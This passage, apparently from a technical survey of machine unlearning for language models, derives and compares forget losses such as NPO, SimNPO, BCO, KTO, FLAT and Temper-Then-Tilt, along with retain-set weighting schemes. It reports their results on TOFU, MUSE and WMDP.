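Then σ(m) is the token's share of the probability when only these k + 1 candidates compete (exactly so for β = 1). The developer picks a largest acceptable share ρ, which corresponds to a margin of τ = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). The loss for a token is

max(0, m − (τ − η)) / η

where η is a small safety gap. Once the margin falls below τ − η, both the loss and its gradient are exactly zero, whereas NPO's weight shrinks but never vanishes. A KL retain term holds the model near the original elsewhere. During training, the program also checks 8 to 16 forget examples and stops as soon as the fraction of tokens with a share above ρ is at most α.

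This condition gives a guarantee that the log-ratio cannot give on its own. If β = 1 and at least a fraction 1 − α of an answer's T tokens satisfy it, then

p(y | x) ≤ ρ^⌈(1 − α)T⌉

For a 20-token answer with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, at least 18 tokens must comply, so the chance of reproducing the answer is at most about 1 in 262,000. A model that suppresses only the first token and would readily complete the rest fails the test on the other 19, even if its log-ratio is very good.

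On TOFU's 20-author task, MASC finished in 88 seconds, compared with 542 for SimNPO and 983 for NPO with a retain term, and had the highest utility of the three (0.67, against 0.60 and 0.52). Part of the speedup may come from training only small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, instead of the full model. On the Harry Potter books, MASC took 65 seconds, compared with 44 minutes for SimNPO, and scored close to the retrained model both on questions about the forgotten books (30.9 against 30.3) and on retained knowledge (65.3 against 68.7). It did worse on the news articles, where its forget-set score fell too far, to 19.4 against the retrained model's 32.6. Its retained-knowledge score there was only 23.1, compared with 37.0 for SimNPO and 55.3 for the retrained model.

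The stopping rule doesn't transfer to the older losses. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that the same statistic stayed near its starting value under SimNPO and under gradient ascent with a retain term, but fell steadily under MASC over the same number of forget tokens. The guarantee also covers only the exact wording. Because MASC gives the most likely alternatives the largest logit increases, it can move probability to paraphrases, as gradient ascent does.

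### What a bounded loss does not fix

Bounding the loss from below does not protect the model's other abilities. On both MUSE tasks, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that NPO without a retain term ended with a score of zero on retained knowledge, the same as gradient ascent. NPO drifts from the original model more slowly than gradient ascent, but not slowly enough to preserve that knowledge over the length of training. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, SimNPO, which, like NPO, forgets by moving away from the original model and loses some utility as a result. On WMDP's biology task, both methods reduced the hazardous knowledge score to 26 per cent, but MMLU fell from 59 per cent to 44 under NPO and 48 under SimNPO. RMU, which alters only a few layers, kept MMLU at 57 per cent, with a hazardous knowledge score of 32 per cent.

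NPO's loss is lowest when the refused text has zero probability, but a retrained model would give it more than that, so training to the bound suppresses the text too much. On MUSE's news articles, this over-suppression gave NPO a privacy leakage score of 109 and SimNPO a score of 73, where zero is ideal, so the forgotten articles remained identifiable.

Like gradient ascent, these losses don't specify what the model should produce in place of the refused text. In Fan and colleagues' samples from TOFU, a model unlearned with NPO broke off some answers with stray German words such as "Hinweis" and then repeated itself. The SimNPO model didn't produce the German words, but both models repeated the word "running" when asked about one invented author's writing style.

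## Binary classification of acceptable and refused text

NPO uses only refused text, so a developer who wants to protect the model's other knowledge has to add a separate loss. A binary classification objective uses both acceptable and refused text in one loss. Each training text is labeled acceptable or refused, and training adjusts the model until its own score for the text matches the label.

One advantage of binary classification is that its data is easier to collect. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, and someone has to write or choose the better one, whereas binary classification needs only a label on each text. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, point out that such yes-or-no judgements are more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. A developer who is removing refused content already has these labels, since the forget set is one class and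 the retain set is the other. The developer can also add refusals to the acceptable class if the model is meant to give them.

The four designs differ in where the score comes from. Unlikelihood training uses the probability of a single token. DIRECTOR adds a classifier to the network that writes the text. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) use the log-ratio of a whole answer. Temper-Then-Tilt, from 2026, freezes the language model and trains a separate classifier to correct its predictions. Only Temper-Then-Tilt began as an unlearning method. The others come from work on repetitive, toxic or unhelpful replies, and most of the evidence for them concerns those problems.

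### A penalty on each refused token

Klochkov's loss for refused tokens is the penalty used in unlikelihood training, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. Acceptable tokens get the ordinary prediction loss, −log p, so p is treated as the probability that the token is acceptable. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the penalty to stop models repeating themselves. When an ordinary model always chose the most probable next token, 43 per cent of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. The new loss penalised tokens that had already appeared in the context, while still training the model on the correct next token. In a second version, the model wrote a continuation and the loss penalised the repeated parts, which greatly reduced repetition in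 under 1,500 updates.

Unlike repetition, refused text comes with no correct next token to learn instead. In the earlier example of the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro, the probabilities are 0.90 for "historical", 0.08 for "period" and 0.02 for "romance". One unlikelihood step of size 1 on the logits cuts "historical" to 0.66, whereas gradient ascent cut it only to 0.884. But "period" rises to 0.30, so nine-tenths of the removed probability goes to a near-synonym. Unlikelihood's advantage over gradient ascent comes later, when its updates shrink as the token's probability falls.

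The direct evidence on unlearning with the binary classification loss comes from Klochkov's test on MUSE's news articles. With the usual optimiser, the loss produced less forgetting than gradient ascent.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, make the model supply the missing alternative. For each refused token, their method samples another token from the model's k most probable predictions and compares the two logits:

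L_CRINGE = log(1 + exp(z_refused − z_sampled))

Acceptable text keeps the ordinary prediction loss. On refused text, the gradient pushes the refused token's logit down and the sampled token's logit up with equal strength, and it shrinks once the sampled token's logit is much higher. In the example, the method would sample "period" four times in five, and the gradient's strength would then be 0.92, so the loss would usually train the model to give this near-synonym.

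The method's repeated rounds of training may help with this. After each round, the model writes new answers, a classifier labels them, and they are added to the training data. If the classifier recognised "period fiction" as refused, the next round would penalise it. Adolphs and colleagues report that one round beat most of the alternatives they tried and that repeated rounds did best on all three of their tasks (safe replies, avoiding contradictions and open-ended conversation). None of these tasks tests whether a model has forgotten a fact.

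They also adapted a model by Stahlberg and Kumar that replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each token in the vocabulary, so lowering one token's output does not automatically raise another's. A pretrained model with a softmax would have to learn to use the new output layer, which makes this a larger change than a new loss.

### A classifier head inside the generator

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, keep the language model's output layer and add a second one beside it. Both read the same internal representations. The new layer, or head, estimates for every possible next token whether the text would still be acceptable with that token added. Ordinary text trains the language head, and labelled text trains the classifier head. When the model writes, it multiplies their outputs:

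p(v) ∝ p_language(v) × p_acceptable(v)ʷ

where the exponent w sets how much influence the classifier has.

The main test used a 400-million-parameter chat model and toxic prompts. A separate safety classifier judged 61 per cent of the original model's replies safe, and 90 per cent of DIRECTOR's. Human evaluators judged 54 of the original model's 150 replies safe, and 107 of DIRECTOR's 150. In ordinary conversation, word overlap with human replies barely changed, from 0.159 to 0.156. The head scores the whole vocabulary at once, so it adds little to the running time.

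Arora and colleagues also trained the head alone, with the rest of the network frozen. On toxic prompts the share of safe replies fell to 78 per cent, so much of the gain had come from changes to the shared network. On a task about avoiding contradictions, the frozen version did almost as well as the full one (91.4 against 92.1 per cent), so the head can sometimes produce nearly all of the gain while the language model stays the same. This is a weakness when the aim is to remove refused content. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can set w to zero and restore the ordinary language model, including any refused content it retains.

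### Deriving the BCO loss

BCO needs no extra head because it reads the classifier's score from the language model itself. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, take the probability that a text is acceptable to be

σ(βr − δ)

where r is the text's log-ratio and δ is a threshold. A text counts as more likely acceptable than refused when βr is above δ. The standard classification loss, binary cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

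L_BCO = average over acceptable texts of −log σ(βr − δ) + average over refused texts of −log σ(δ − βr)

To see how this relates to DPO, take one acceptable answer with log-ratio r₊ and one refused answer with log-ratio r₋. Write a = βr₊ − δ and b = δ − βr₋, which measure how far each answer lies on the correct side of the threshold. The threshold cancels in the sum, so a + b = β(r₊ − r₋), the margin inside the DPO loss. Multiplying out the two classification probabilities gives

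σ(a) × σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b)

σ(a + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a+b))

The first denominator has two extra positive terms, so σ(a)σ(b) is always smaller than σ(a + b). Taking minus the logarithm reverses the inequality:

−log σ(β(r₊ − r₋)) < −log σ(a) − log σ(b)

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the BCO loss. Reducing the BCO loss towards zero therefore also pushes the DPO loss towards zero, even if nobody compared the labelled texts with each other.

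The gap between the losses depends on e^−a + e^−b. For a given margin, this sum is smallest when a and b are equal, which puts δ halfway between βr₊ and βr₋. With unpaired data, Jung and colleagues set δ halfway between the average βr of acceptable texts and that of refused texts, and smooth it with a moving average during training.

### NPO as half of a classifier

With δ = 0, the refused half of the BCO loss is

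−log σ(−βr) = log(1 + exp(βr))

This is the NPO loss without its constant factor of 2/β. NPO thus trains a binary classifier on refused examples only. The classifier can reach a low loss by classifying everything as refused, which for a language model means lowering the probability of all text. This is one way to explain why NPO's bounded loss does not by itself protect the model's other abilities.

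The identity also connects BCO to the best version of NPO. If the whole BCO loss is multiplied by 2/β and δ is kept at 0, both halves have a gradient weight of exactly 1 at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero. NPO with an equally weighted prediction loss on the retain set has the same weights, so the two methods take the same first step on the same data. After that, the weight on retained text stays at 1 in this version of NPO, but in BCO it rises towards 2 if the text loses probability and falls towards 0 if it gains probability. BCO would therefore shift weight to the acceptable texts that training has made less likely.

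### Weights at thresholds of 0 and −2

The gradient of the BCO loss is the gradient of each text's log-probability multiplied by β and a weight factor:

acceptable text, pushed up: σ(δ − βr)

refused text, pushed down: σ(βr − δ)

The table gives these factors for β = 0.1.

| Log-ratio r | Refused, δ = 0 | Acceptable, δ = 0 | Refused, δ = −2 | Acceptable, δ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
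| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With δ = 0, both classes start with a factor of 0.5. The loss on acceptable text keeps falling as r rises above 0, so training pushes the likelihood of this text above its original value, whereas a KL retain term would only preserve it. The factor may never shrink much. If the 20-token example were acceptable text, its log-ratio would be at most 4.5, reached at probability 1, so its factor could not drop below 0.39. Only the shrinking gradient of the log-probability slows training, and with a small retain set the model could memorise those texts.

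A threshold of −2 suits removal better at the start, when the factor is 0.88 on refused text and only 0.12 on acceptable text. It also keeps pushing refused text down for longer, since the refused factor is still 0.5 at r = −20. However, it responds slowly to damage. By the time the factor for the acceptable 20-token answer reached 0.5, at r = −20, the answer's average token probability would already have dropped from 0.8 to 0.29. The nearest experimental evidence is discouraging, since Fan and colleagues found that raising SimNPO's constant γ, which acts as a negative threshold, reduced utility.

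Jung and colleagues' moving threshold creates a different problem. The next table shows three cases from the discussion of DPO that DPO could not distinguish from one another.

| r, acceptable answer | r, refused answer | Acceptable factor, δ = 0 | Refused factor, δ = 0 | Both factors, δ halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| +20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| −10 | −30 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

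With a fixed threshold of 0, the refused answer keeps its full starting weight until its probability falls, and training strongly raises the probability of an acceptable answer that has become less likely. The halfway threshold shifts as the answers' probabilities change, which removes both effects and makes BCO more like DPO, including the feature of DPO that causes trouble in unlearning.

Like NPO, BCO depends on text length. A refused document of 1,000 tokens reaches r = −50 when each token's probability has fallen by only about 5 per cent. With δ = 0, the classifier then assigns a probability above 99 per cent that the document is refused, even though the model predicts the text almost as well as before. Good classification therefore does not show that the model has forgotten a long text, unless the score is divided by length as in SimNPO.

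### What BCO's alignment results can support

Jung and colleagues tested BCO on alignment, which here means training a model to give replies that people prefer. They used models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. On two datasets of paired answers, plain classification with δ = 0 did worse than DPO. Classification with the moving threshold did better than plain classification in all four combinations of model and dataset, and beat DPO in two of them.

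The full method has another component, for cases where the two labels come from different kinds of prompt. A chatbot that writes well but codes badly will collect approval mostly on writing prompts and complaints mostly on coding prompts. BCO corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each refused text by

p(acceptable | prompt) / p(refused | prompt)

which a small classifier estimates from the prompt alone. In a test with unpaired labels, the smaller model's replies beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 12.2 per cent of the time with plain classification. The moving threshold raised this to 13.8 per cent, the prompt weighting to 14.8 and the two together to 16.2.

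The prompt weighting would be harmful in unlearning, because prompts about refused content are supposed to differ from the others. If the small classifier assigns a 99 per cent probability that a question about virus transmission belongs to the refused class, the formula multiplies that question's loss by about 0.01, which almost eliminates the forgetting. A developer would have to leave the weighting out or match every refused prompt with similar acceptable ones.

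One of the alignment experiments resembles unlearning. Jung and colleagues took most of the approved answers from one task and most of the rejected answers from another, with only a quarter of the prompts carrying both labels. Without the prompt weighting, BCO made the model worse at the second task. That is a failure in alignment, but it suggests that unpaired labels can lower performance on a chosen subject. It does not show whether the model lost any knowledge.

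Jung and colleagues did not test BCO on TOFU, MUSE, WMDP or RWKU, and later unlearning studies tend to leave it out of their comparisons. For instance, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses gradient ascent, NPO, DPO, refusal training and entropy maximisation as its baseline forget losses. The argument for BCO as an unlearning method is therefore based on its formula and its similarity to NPO rather than direct tests.

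### KTO and its poor showing on TOFU

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes against a reference point and react more strongly to losses than to gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues turn this into a loss with a reference point z and a separate weight λ for each label:

acceptable text: λ₊ × [1 − σ(βr − z)]

refused text: λ₋ × [1 − σ(z − βr)]

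The reference point estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. In practice it is an average log-ratio over mismatched prompts and answers, with a minimum of zero.

Each bracket in KTO's loss is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, whereas BCO takes minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right one. In the gradient, KTO's weight factor is σ(βr − z) × σ(z − βr), which peaks at 0.25 when βr equals z and falls toward zero as they move apart. This limits the influence of a text that the model classifies very wrongly, which helps if its label is a mistake but is a drawback for protecting knowledge. If an acceptable text has fallen to r = −50 and z is 0, BCO pushes it back up with a factor of 0.993, while KTO's factor is 0.007.

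In alignment, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer acceptable examples, which is encouraging for developers with far more of one kind of text than the other. *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, describes its separate treatment of the labels as robust to imbalance. Jung and colleagues got less favourable results, with KTO improving the model only about half as much as DPO on one of their paired datasets.

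KTO does have a direct unlearning test, though in an altered form. Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline for NPO on TOFU, with the loss

L = average over the forget set of −(2/β) log σ(z − βr)

This version omits the loss on acceptable text and takes the logarithm, so it is effectively the refused half of BCO's loss with z as the threshold. A second version added the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Unlike NPO with a retain term, neither version passed the 0.05 threshold on the 10-author or 20-author task.

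Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the threshold z is a plausible cause, since it is the only thing that separates this loss from NPO. They estimated z from the log-ratios of "I don't know" answers to the forget questions. If those answers reached a log-ratio of +20, z would be 2, and the weight on a refused answer whose probability had not yet fallen would be 0.24 instead of NPO's 1. The result is evidence against this choice of threshold, but it is only weak evidence about training on both labels together, because they never applied the classification loss to acceptable text.

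### Two-sided losses with unlearning tests

Two methods that researchers did test on unlearning come closer to a full classifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with only Forget Data*, pair each refused answer with a template answer, such as "I don't know", and train the model to make the two as distinguishable as possible. Their method, FLAT, measures the difference with an f-divergence, a family of distances between probability distributions that includes the KL divergence. The usual way to estimate an f-divergence is to maximise

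average over template answers of g(v) − average over refused answers of f*(g(v))

where v is the model's score for an answer, and the functions g and f* depend on the divergence. For one of the four divergences they list, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the functions are

g(v) = log [ 2 / (1 + e^−v) ]

f*(u) = −log(2 − e^u)

Substituting them turns the expression into

2 log 2 + average over template answers of log σ(v) + average over refused answers of log σ(−v)

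Maximising this is the same as minimising binary cross-entropy. With this divergence, FLAT is a binary classifier that separates template answers from refused ones. It differs from BCO mainly in its score, which needs no reference model.

Wang and colleagues report that FLAT forgets better than earlier methods on Harry Potter, MUSE and TOFU, with little harm to other abilities. This is the strongest sign that a two-sided classification loss can work for unlearning. But FLAT loses the advantage of unpaired labels, since every refused answer needs a template. It also leaves out the retain set on purpose. Wang and colleagues argue that different questions often get similar answers, so training on retained text can make it harder to separate what to keep from what to forget. If they are right, adding a large acceptable class does not always help.

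*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) applies the two labels to individual words within a refused text. In a sentence about where an author was born, the name of the city is unwanted and the rest is general language. GPT-4 can assign the labels. Another method hides each word and labels it general if DistilBERT, a small language model, predicts it from the context.

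They began by applying NPO to the unwanted words alone. On TOFU's 10-author task, ordinary NPO had cut the utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. With the restricted version, the model did better but still lost 74 per cent of its utility, and the prediction loss on the general words rose even though the objective did not target them. Adding an ordinary prediction loss on those words slowed the decline considerably. This supports the idea behind a two-sided loss, that a model needs positive training on neighbouring material as well as precise targets for removal.

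Their final objective also changes the score. It replaces the log-ratio with the average change in the unwanted words' logits:

L = −(2/β) log σ(β × average of (z_ref − z)) − log p(general words)

where z_ref is a word's logit under the reference model. A model can lower a word's probability by raising every other logit, but that does not reduce this loss. On the same task, the method kept most of the model's utility at about the same forget quality as NPO.

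### A separate classifier on a frozen model

Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, do not fine-tune the language model at all. They treat its output distribution p as a mixture of acceptable text p_a and refused text p_f, where φ is the refused share:

p(text) = (1 − φ) × p_a(text) + φ × p_f(text)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given text came from the acceptable part is (1 − φ) × p_a(text) / p(text). Multiplying p by this probability and rescaling gives p_a, so a classifier that computed the probability exactly would be enough to recover p_a, the distribution without the refused text, from p.

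Real classifiers make errors, and Block and colleagues prove how these carry over. Let ε be the amount by which the classifier's cross-entropy loss exceeds the best possible value. The error on acceptable text, measured by KL divergence, is at most ε / (1 − φ), so a good classifier preserves that text well. The error on refused text, measured as the average gap between the corrected distribution and p_a where refused text is concentrated, has a much weaker bound:

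forget error ≤ M × √(2ε / (1 − φ))

where M is the highest density that p_f reaches anywhere. If the model has memorised a few texts very sharply, M is huge and the guarantee is worthless.

They also show that a better proof could not remove the dependence on M. Suppose that acceptable and refused texts do not overlap and that p_f is uniform over the refused ones. For any ε, there is then a classifier with an excess loss of at most ε and

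forget error ≥ M × φ(1 − e^(−ε/φ)) / (1 − φe^(−ε/φ))

This classifier identifies all acceptable text correctly but gives every refused text a small chance of being acceptable. With φ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that chance is about 1 per cent, and refused text makes up 0.11 per cent of the corrected output. This would hardly matter if the refused text were spread over a million documents, but if it were a single password, it would appear about once in 900 outputs.

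The same thing can happen with single words. Suppose the model gives a memorised word a probability of 0.999 and a harmless alternative 0.001, while the classifier gives the memorised word a 1 per cent chance of being acceptable and the alternative a 100 per cent chance. If we multiply each word's probability by its chance of being acceptable and rescale, the memorised word still has a probability of 0.91.

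Block and colleagues therefore flatten the model's distribution before they apply the classifier:

corrected p ∝ p^(1/T) × classifier's probability of acceptable

At temperature T = 2, the memorised word's probability falls to 0.24, and at T = 4 to 0.05. In the general bound, the factor M becomes M^(1/T), but the dependence on ε gets worse and a new error term appears, because tempering also flattens the distribution over acceptable text. This does the most damage where that distribution is sharply peaked, as it is for well-known facts. The theorems cover models that generate continuous data without a prompt, so they are only a guide for language models.

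For language models, the classifier is a small layer that takes the frozen model's internal representations as input. Block and colleagues tested it on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Answer overlap in the table is the harmonic mean of word overlap with the true answers on three sets of questions, which cover the remaining authors, real authors and world facts.

| Method | Forget quality, 10 authors | Answer overlap, 10 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Answer overlap, 20 authors |
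|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| DPO with a refusal | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The classifier has 2.65 million parameters, 0.03 per cent of the model's size. With the representations computed in advance, it trained in about 5 seconds on the 10-author task, compared with 21 minutes for NPO.

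The paper's own measure, answer overlap, favours this method, but SimNPO did better on both tasks on TOFU's standard utility score (0.65 and 0.66, against 0.61). This method scored lower because tempering cut the average probability of correct answers about the remaining authors from 0.99 to 0.42. Tempering preserves the ranking of tokens by probability, so a model that always picks the most probable token writes much the same text. A model that samples from the tempered probabilities would probably make more mistakes.

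The classifier leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the classifier can still get all of the refused text. The method therefore suits developers who serve the model from their own computers and keep the weights private.

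## What protects the model's other abilities

Freezing the language model and correcting its output with a separate classifier leaves the model's weights intact. Fine-tuning is riskier because acceptable and refused text share the same parameters. Much of the work on unlearning tries to limit the damage through the forget loss, on the reasoning that a loss that levels off, like NPO's, will stop changing the weights before it does much harm. The alternative is to rely on the retain term and the choice of training data.

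Zhou and colleagues, who penalised only the unwanted words in each text, also tested older losses on MUSE with and without ordinary training on the retain set. The table gives each model's score on questions about the material it should keep.

| Forget loss | News, alone | News, with retain-set training | Books, alone | Books, with retain-set training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
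| NPO | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 45.8 | 1.2 | 52.7 |
| Retrained model | 55.3 | 55.3 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

On this benchmark, models trained without a retain set lost almost everything they were supposed to keep, whichever forget loss they used. With retain-set training, how much they kept depended heavily on the forget loss. On the news articles, SimNPO kept more than gradient ascent partly because it forgot less, scoring 53.0 on the articles it was supposed to forget, compared with 21.2 for gradient ascent. On the books, weaker forgetting can't explain SimNPO's lead, because all three methods scored below 2 on the material they were supposed to forget.

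### What the two retain terms miss

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set. On retained text, the prediction loss pushes logits in the opposite direction from gradient ascent, raising the actual next token's logit by 1 − p and lowering the others, where p is the model's probability for a token. The KL term, KL(p_ref ‖ p), instead changes each token's logit by p_ref − p, where p_ref is the reference model's probability for that token.

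Suppose the reference model gives "novel" a probability of 0.6, "book" 0.3 and "story" 0.1, and the retained text continues with "novel". At the first step, the prediction loss pushes "novel" up with a strength of 0.4. The KL term has no effect yet because the two models are identical. Suppose forgetting then shifts the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The prediction loss now pushes "novel" up by 0.6 and both alternatives down. The KL term pushes "novel" up by 0.2 and "book" down by 0.2, and doesn't push "story" either way.

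The KL term preserves reasonable alternatives to the words in the retained text, but it responds only after some damage has occurred. The prediction loss responds more strongly but can make the model overconfident about a small retain set. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* that much of the training this loss adds is unnecessary, because the model already predicts the retained text well when unlearning begins and only needs to stay at that level.

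Neither term directly protects anything outside the retain set. If that set consists of encyclopaedia articles, training includes no examples of how the model should refuse a dangerous request or answer a question that mentions a forgotten topic in passing.

### Why one fixed weight rarely suits the whole run

Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss, g_r the gradient of the retain loss and λ the weight on the retain loss. A small training step of size η changes the two losses by approximately

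forget loss: −η × (‖g_f‖² + λ g_f · g_r)

retain loss: −η × (g_f · g_r + λ‖g_r‖²)

The gradients conflict when their dot product, g_f · g_r, is negative. Some conflict is expected because refused and retained texts share grammar, common words and often subject matter, and one loss lowers the probability of these shared features while the other raises it.

Suppose ‖g_f‖ is 5, ‖g_r‖ is 1 and the dot product is −2.5. The retain loss falls only if λ is above 2.5, and the forget loss falls only if λ is below 10. Later in training, the model fits the retain set more closely and ‖g_r‖ shrinks to 0.1. If ‖g_f‖ and the angle between the gradients stay the same, both losses now fall only if λ is between 25 and 100, so no fixed λ works in both phases.

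If the forget loss levels off, its gradient shrinks and a smaller retain weight is enough. If ‖g_f‖ falls from 5 to 0.5 while ‖g_r‖ is still 1, a weight of just over 0.25 protects the retain set. This may be why, on the news articles, retain-set training helped so much more with NPO than with gradient ascent.

Entesari and colleagues let the weight change during training. They treat retention as a constraint:

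minimise L_forget, subject to L_retain ≤ ε

ε = (1 + α) × the reference model's loss on the retain set

With α = 0.1, for example, the developer accepts a retain loss up to 10 per cent higher than at the start. The method is called primal-dual because it updates the model (the primal variable) and the weight λ (the dual variable) in turn. After some initial epochs with a fixed weight, each model update comes with the weight update

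λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ × (L_retain − ε))

Suppose the retain loss starts at 1.0, so that ε is 1.1, and η_λ is 0.5. If the loss climbs to 1.5, λ grows by 0.2 per step until the retain term is strong enough to bring the loss down. When the loss returns to 1.0, λ shrinks by 0.05 per step. λ can reach zero, and then the retain set has no effect on the update, even if the two conflict. The theory guarantees a solution only when both losses are convex, and they are not convex in a neural network's parameters.

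The method pairs the constraint with a new forget loss, the squared gap between the highest logit and the average logit. Minimizing this loss flattens the model's predictions on refused text. On TOFU's 20-author task, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a utility of 0.68 after unlearning with this method, compared with 0.66 before unlearning, 0.53 under gradient difference and 0.51 under NPO. It also forgot more than the gradient difference, NPO and retrained models. A language model rated the fluency of its answers 7.8 out of 10, compared with 9.7 for the retrained model.

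On MUSE's news articles, the constrained method left the 7-billion-parameter model with less knowledge of the retain set than any of the four competing methods did, although it made the model forget the most. At 13 billion parameters, gradient difference did slightly better on both measures. The competing methods all used λ = 1 without tuning, and the forget losses differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. The constraint also covers only the average loss on the retain set, so the model can get much worse on a few texts if it improves on others.

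### Two kinds of leverage in a linear model

Removing some forget sets damages the model's other abilities more than removing others, even with the same loss and weight. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, October 2026) derives exactly why for linear regression, where a model with parameters θ predicts a number x · θ from an input x. The paper defines the output gap as the difference between an unlearned model's outputs and the retrained model's. Ideally, the gap is zero on both forgotten and retained examples.

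A case with two parameters and one forget example shows the argument. Gradient difference minimises the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, so ρ is the weight on forgetting, and n is the number of training examples. Let h₁ and h₂ measure how firmly the retained data hold each parameter in place. Suppose the first parameter belongs to a feature that is common in the retained data (h₁ = 1) and the second to a rare one (h₂ = 0.1). Two quantities then describe the forget example x:

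- Its self-leverage, k = x₁²/h₁ + x₂²/h₂, is large if the example depends on features that the retained data hardly constrain. It measures how distinctive the example is.
- Its cross-leverage with a retained example u, c = u₁x₁/h₁ + u₂x₂/h₂, measures how strongly the two are tied together.

Let e be the retrained model's error on the forget example and E the unlearned model's error. At the minimum, the push to forget balances the pull of the retained data, which puts each parameter at a distance of (ρ/n) × xᵢE/hᵢ from its retrained value. Multiplying by xᵢ and adding up shows that the prediction on the forget example has moved by sE, where s = ρk/n. The new error is the old error plus this movement:

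E = e + sE, so E = e / (1 − s)

The output gaps follow:

forget example: s × e / (1 − s)

retained example: (ρ/n) × c × e / (1 − s)

The table applies these formulas to three possible forget examples, with ρ/n = 0.05, e = 1 and a retained example that has only the common feature.

| Features of the forget example | Self-leverage k | Cross-leverage c | Gap on the forget example | Gap on the retained example |
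|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common only | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rare only | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both | 11 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.11 |

Forgetting the rare-only example pushes the model far past the retrained model on that example but does not affect the retained one. The third example is as closely connected to the retained data as the first, but forgetting it does twice as much damage to the retained data because its rare feature amplifies the whole update. Doubling ρ would raise s to 1.1 for the third example, and the objective would no longer have a minimum.

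For many examples, the same formula holds with matrices. The gap on any set of inputs a is

(ρ/n) × K_af × (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)⁻¹ × e_f

where K_ff holds the leverage among the forget examples, K_af the leverage between them and the inputs a, and e_f the retrained model's errors on the forget set. NPO and SimNPO insert their weights in front of K_ff and e_f, which changes the gap but generally doesn't remove it. Gradient ascent alone has no retained data to hold the parameters in place, and its gap can be as large as the outputs themselves.

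For neural networks, the formula is an approximation that holds only near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues checked it on two small image datasets by following each objective's solution outward from the retrained model. The predicted and actual gaps correlated at 0.89 to 0.98 on forgotten images and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained ones. The KL divergence from the retrained model was at most 0.00001 under gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, but between 0.7 and 3 under gradient ascent and another method with no retain term. This is fairly direct evidence that the retain term does more than the shape of the forget loss to keep a model near the retrained one.

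### Equal forget loss, different behaviour

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a small network forget one of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Four methods produced models with almost the same prediction loss on that digit, between 4.37 and 4.40, and none of these models ever recognised it. But the typical gap between their logits and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 to 0.509.

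Two models can have the same prediction loss despite such differences, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. At a loss of 4.4, both models give the correct digit a probability of about 0.012, but one may spread the remaining 0.988 over the other nine digits while the other puts all of it on a single wrong digit.

SimNPO had the smallest gap because its forget term was practically switched off. With its default β of 2.5, the weights on the forgotten digit were only about 0.0001, so the model stayed near the retrained one. The small gap is therefore not evidence that SimNPO forgets well. NPO with β = 0.1 behaved much like gradient difference, and swapping the two methods' β values swapped their behaviour. In a problem this small, a retain set that contains all the remaining data can produce nearly the whole result by itself, but nobody has such a retain set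 for a pretrained language model.

The team also computed approximate leverage scores for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU before unlearning. The scores partly predicted which retained examples the training would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49, but did no better than simpler measures such as each example's loss. They could not predict the size of the damage.

### When both sets contain the same facts

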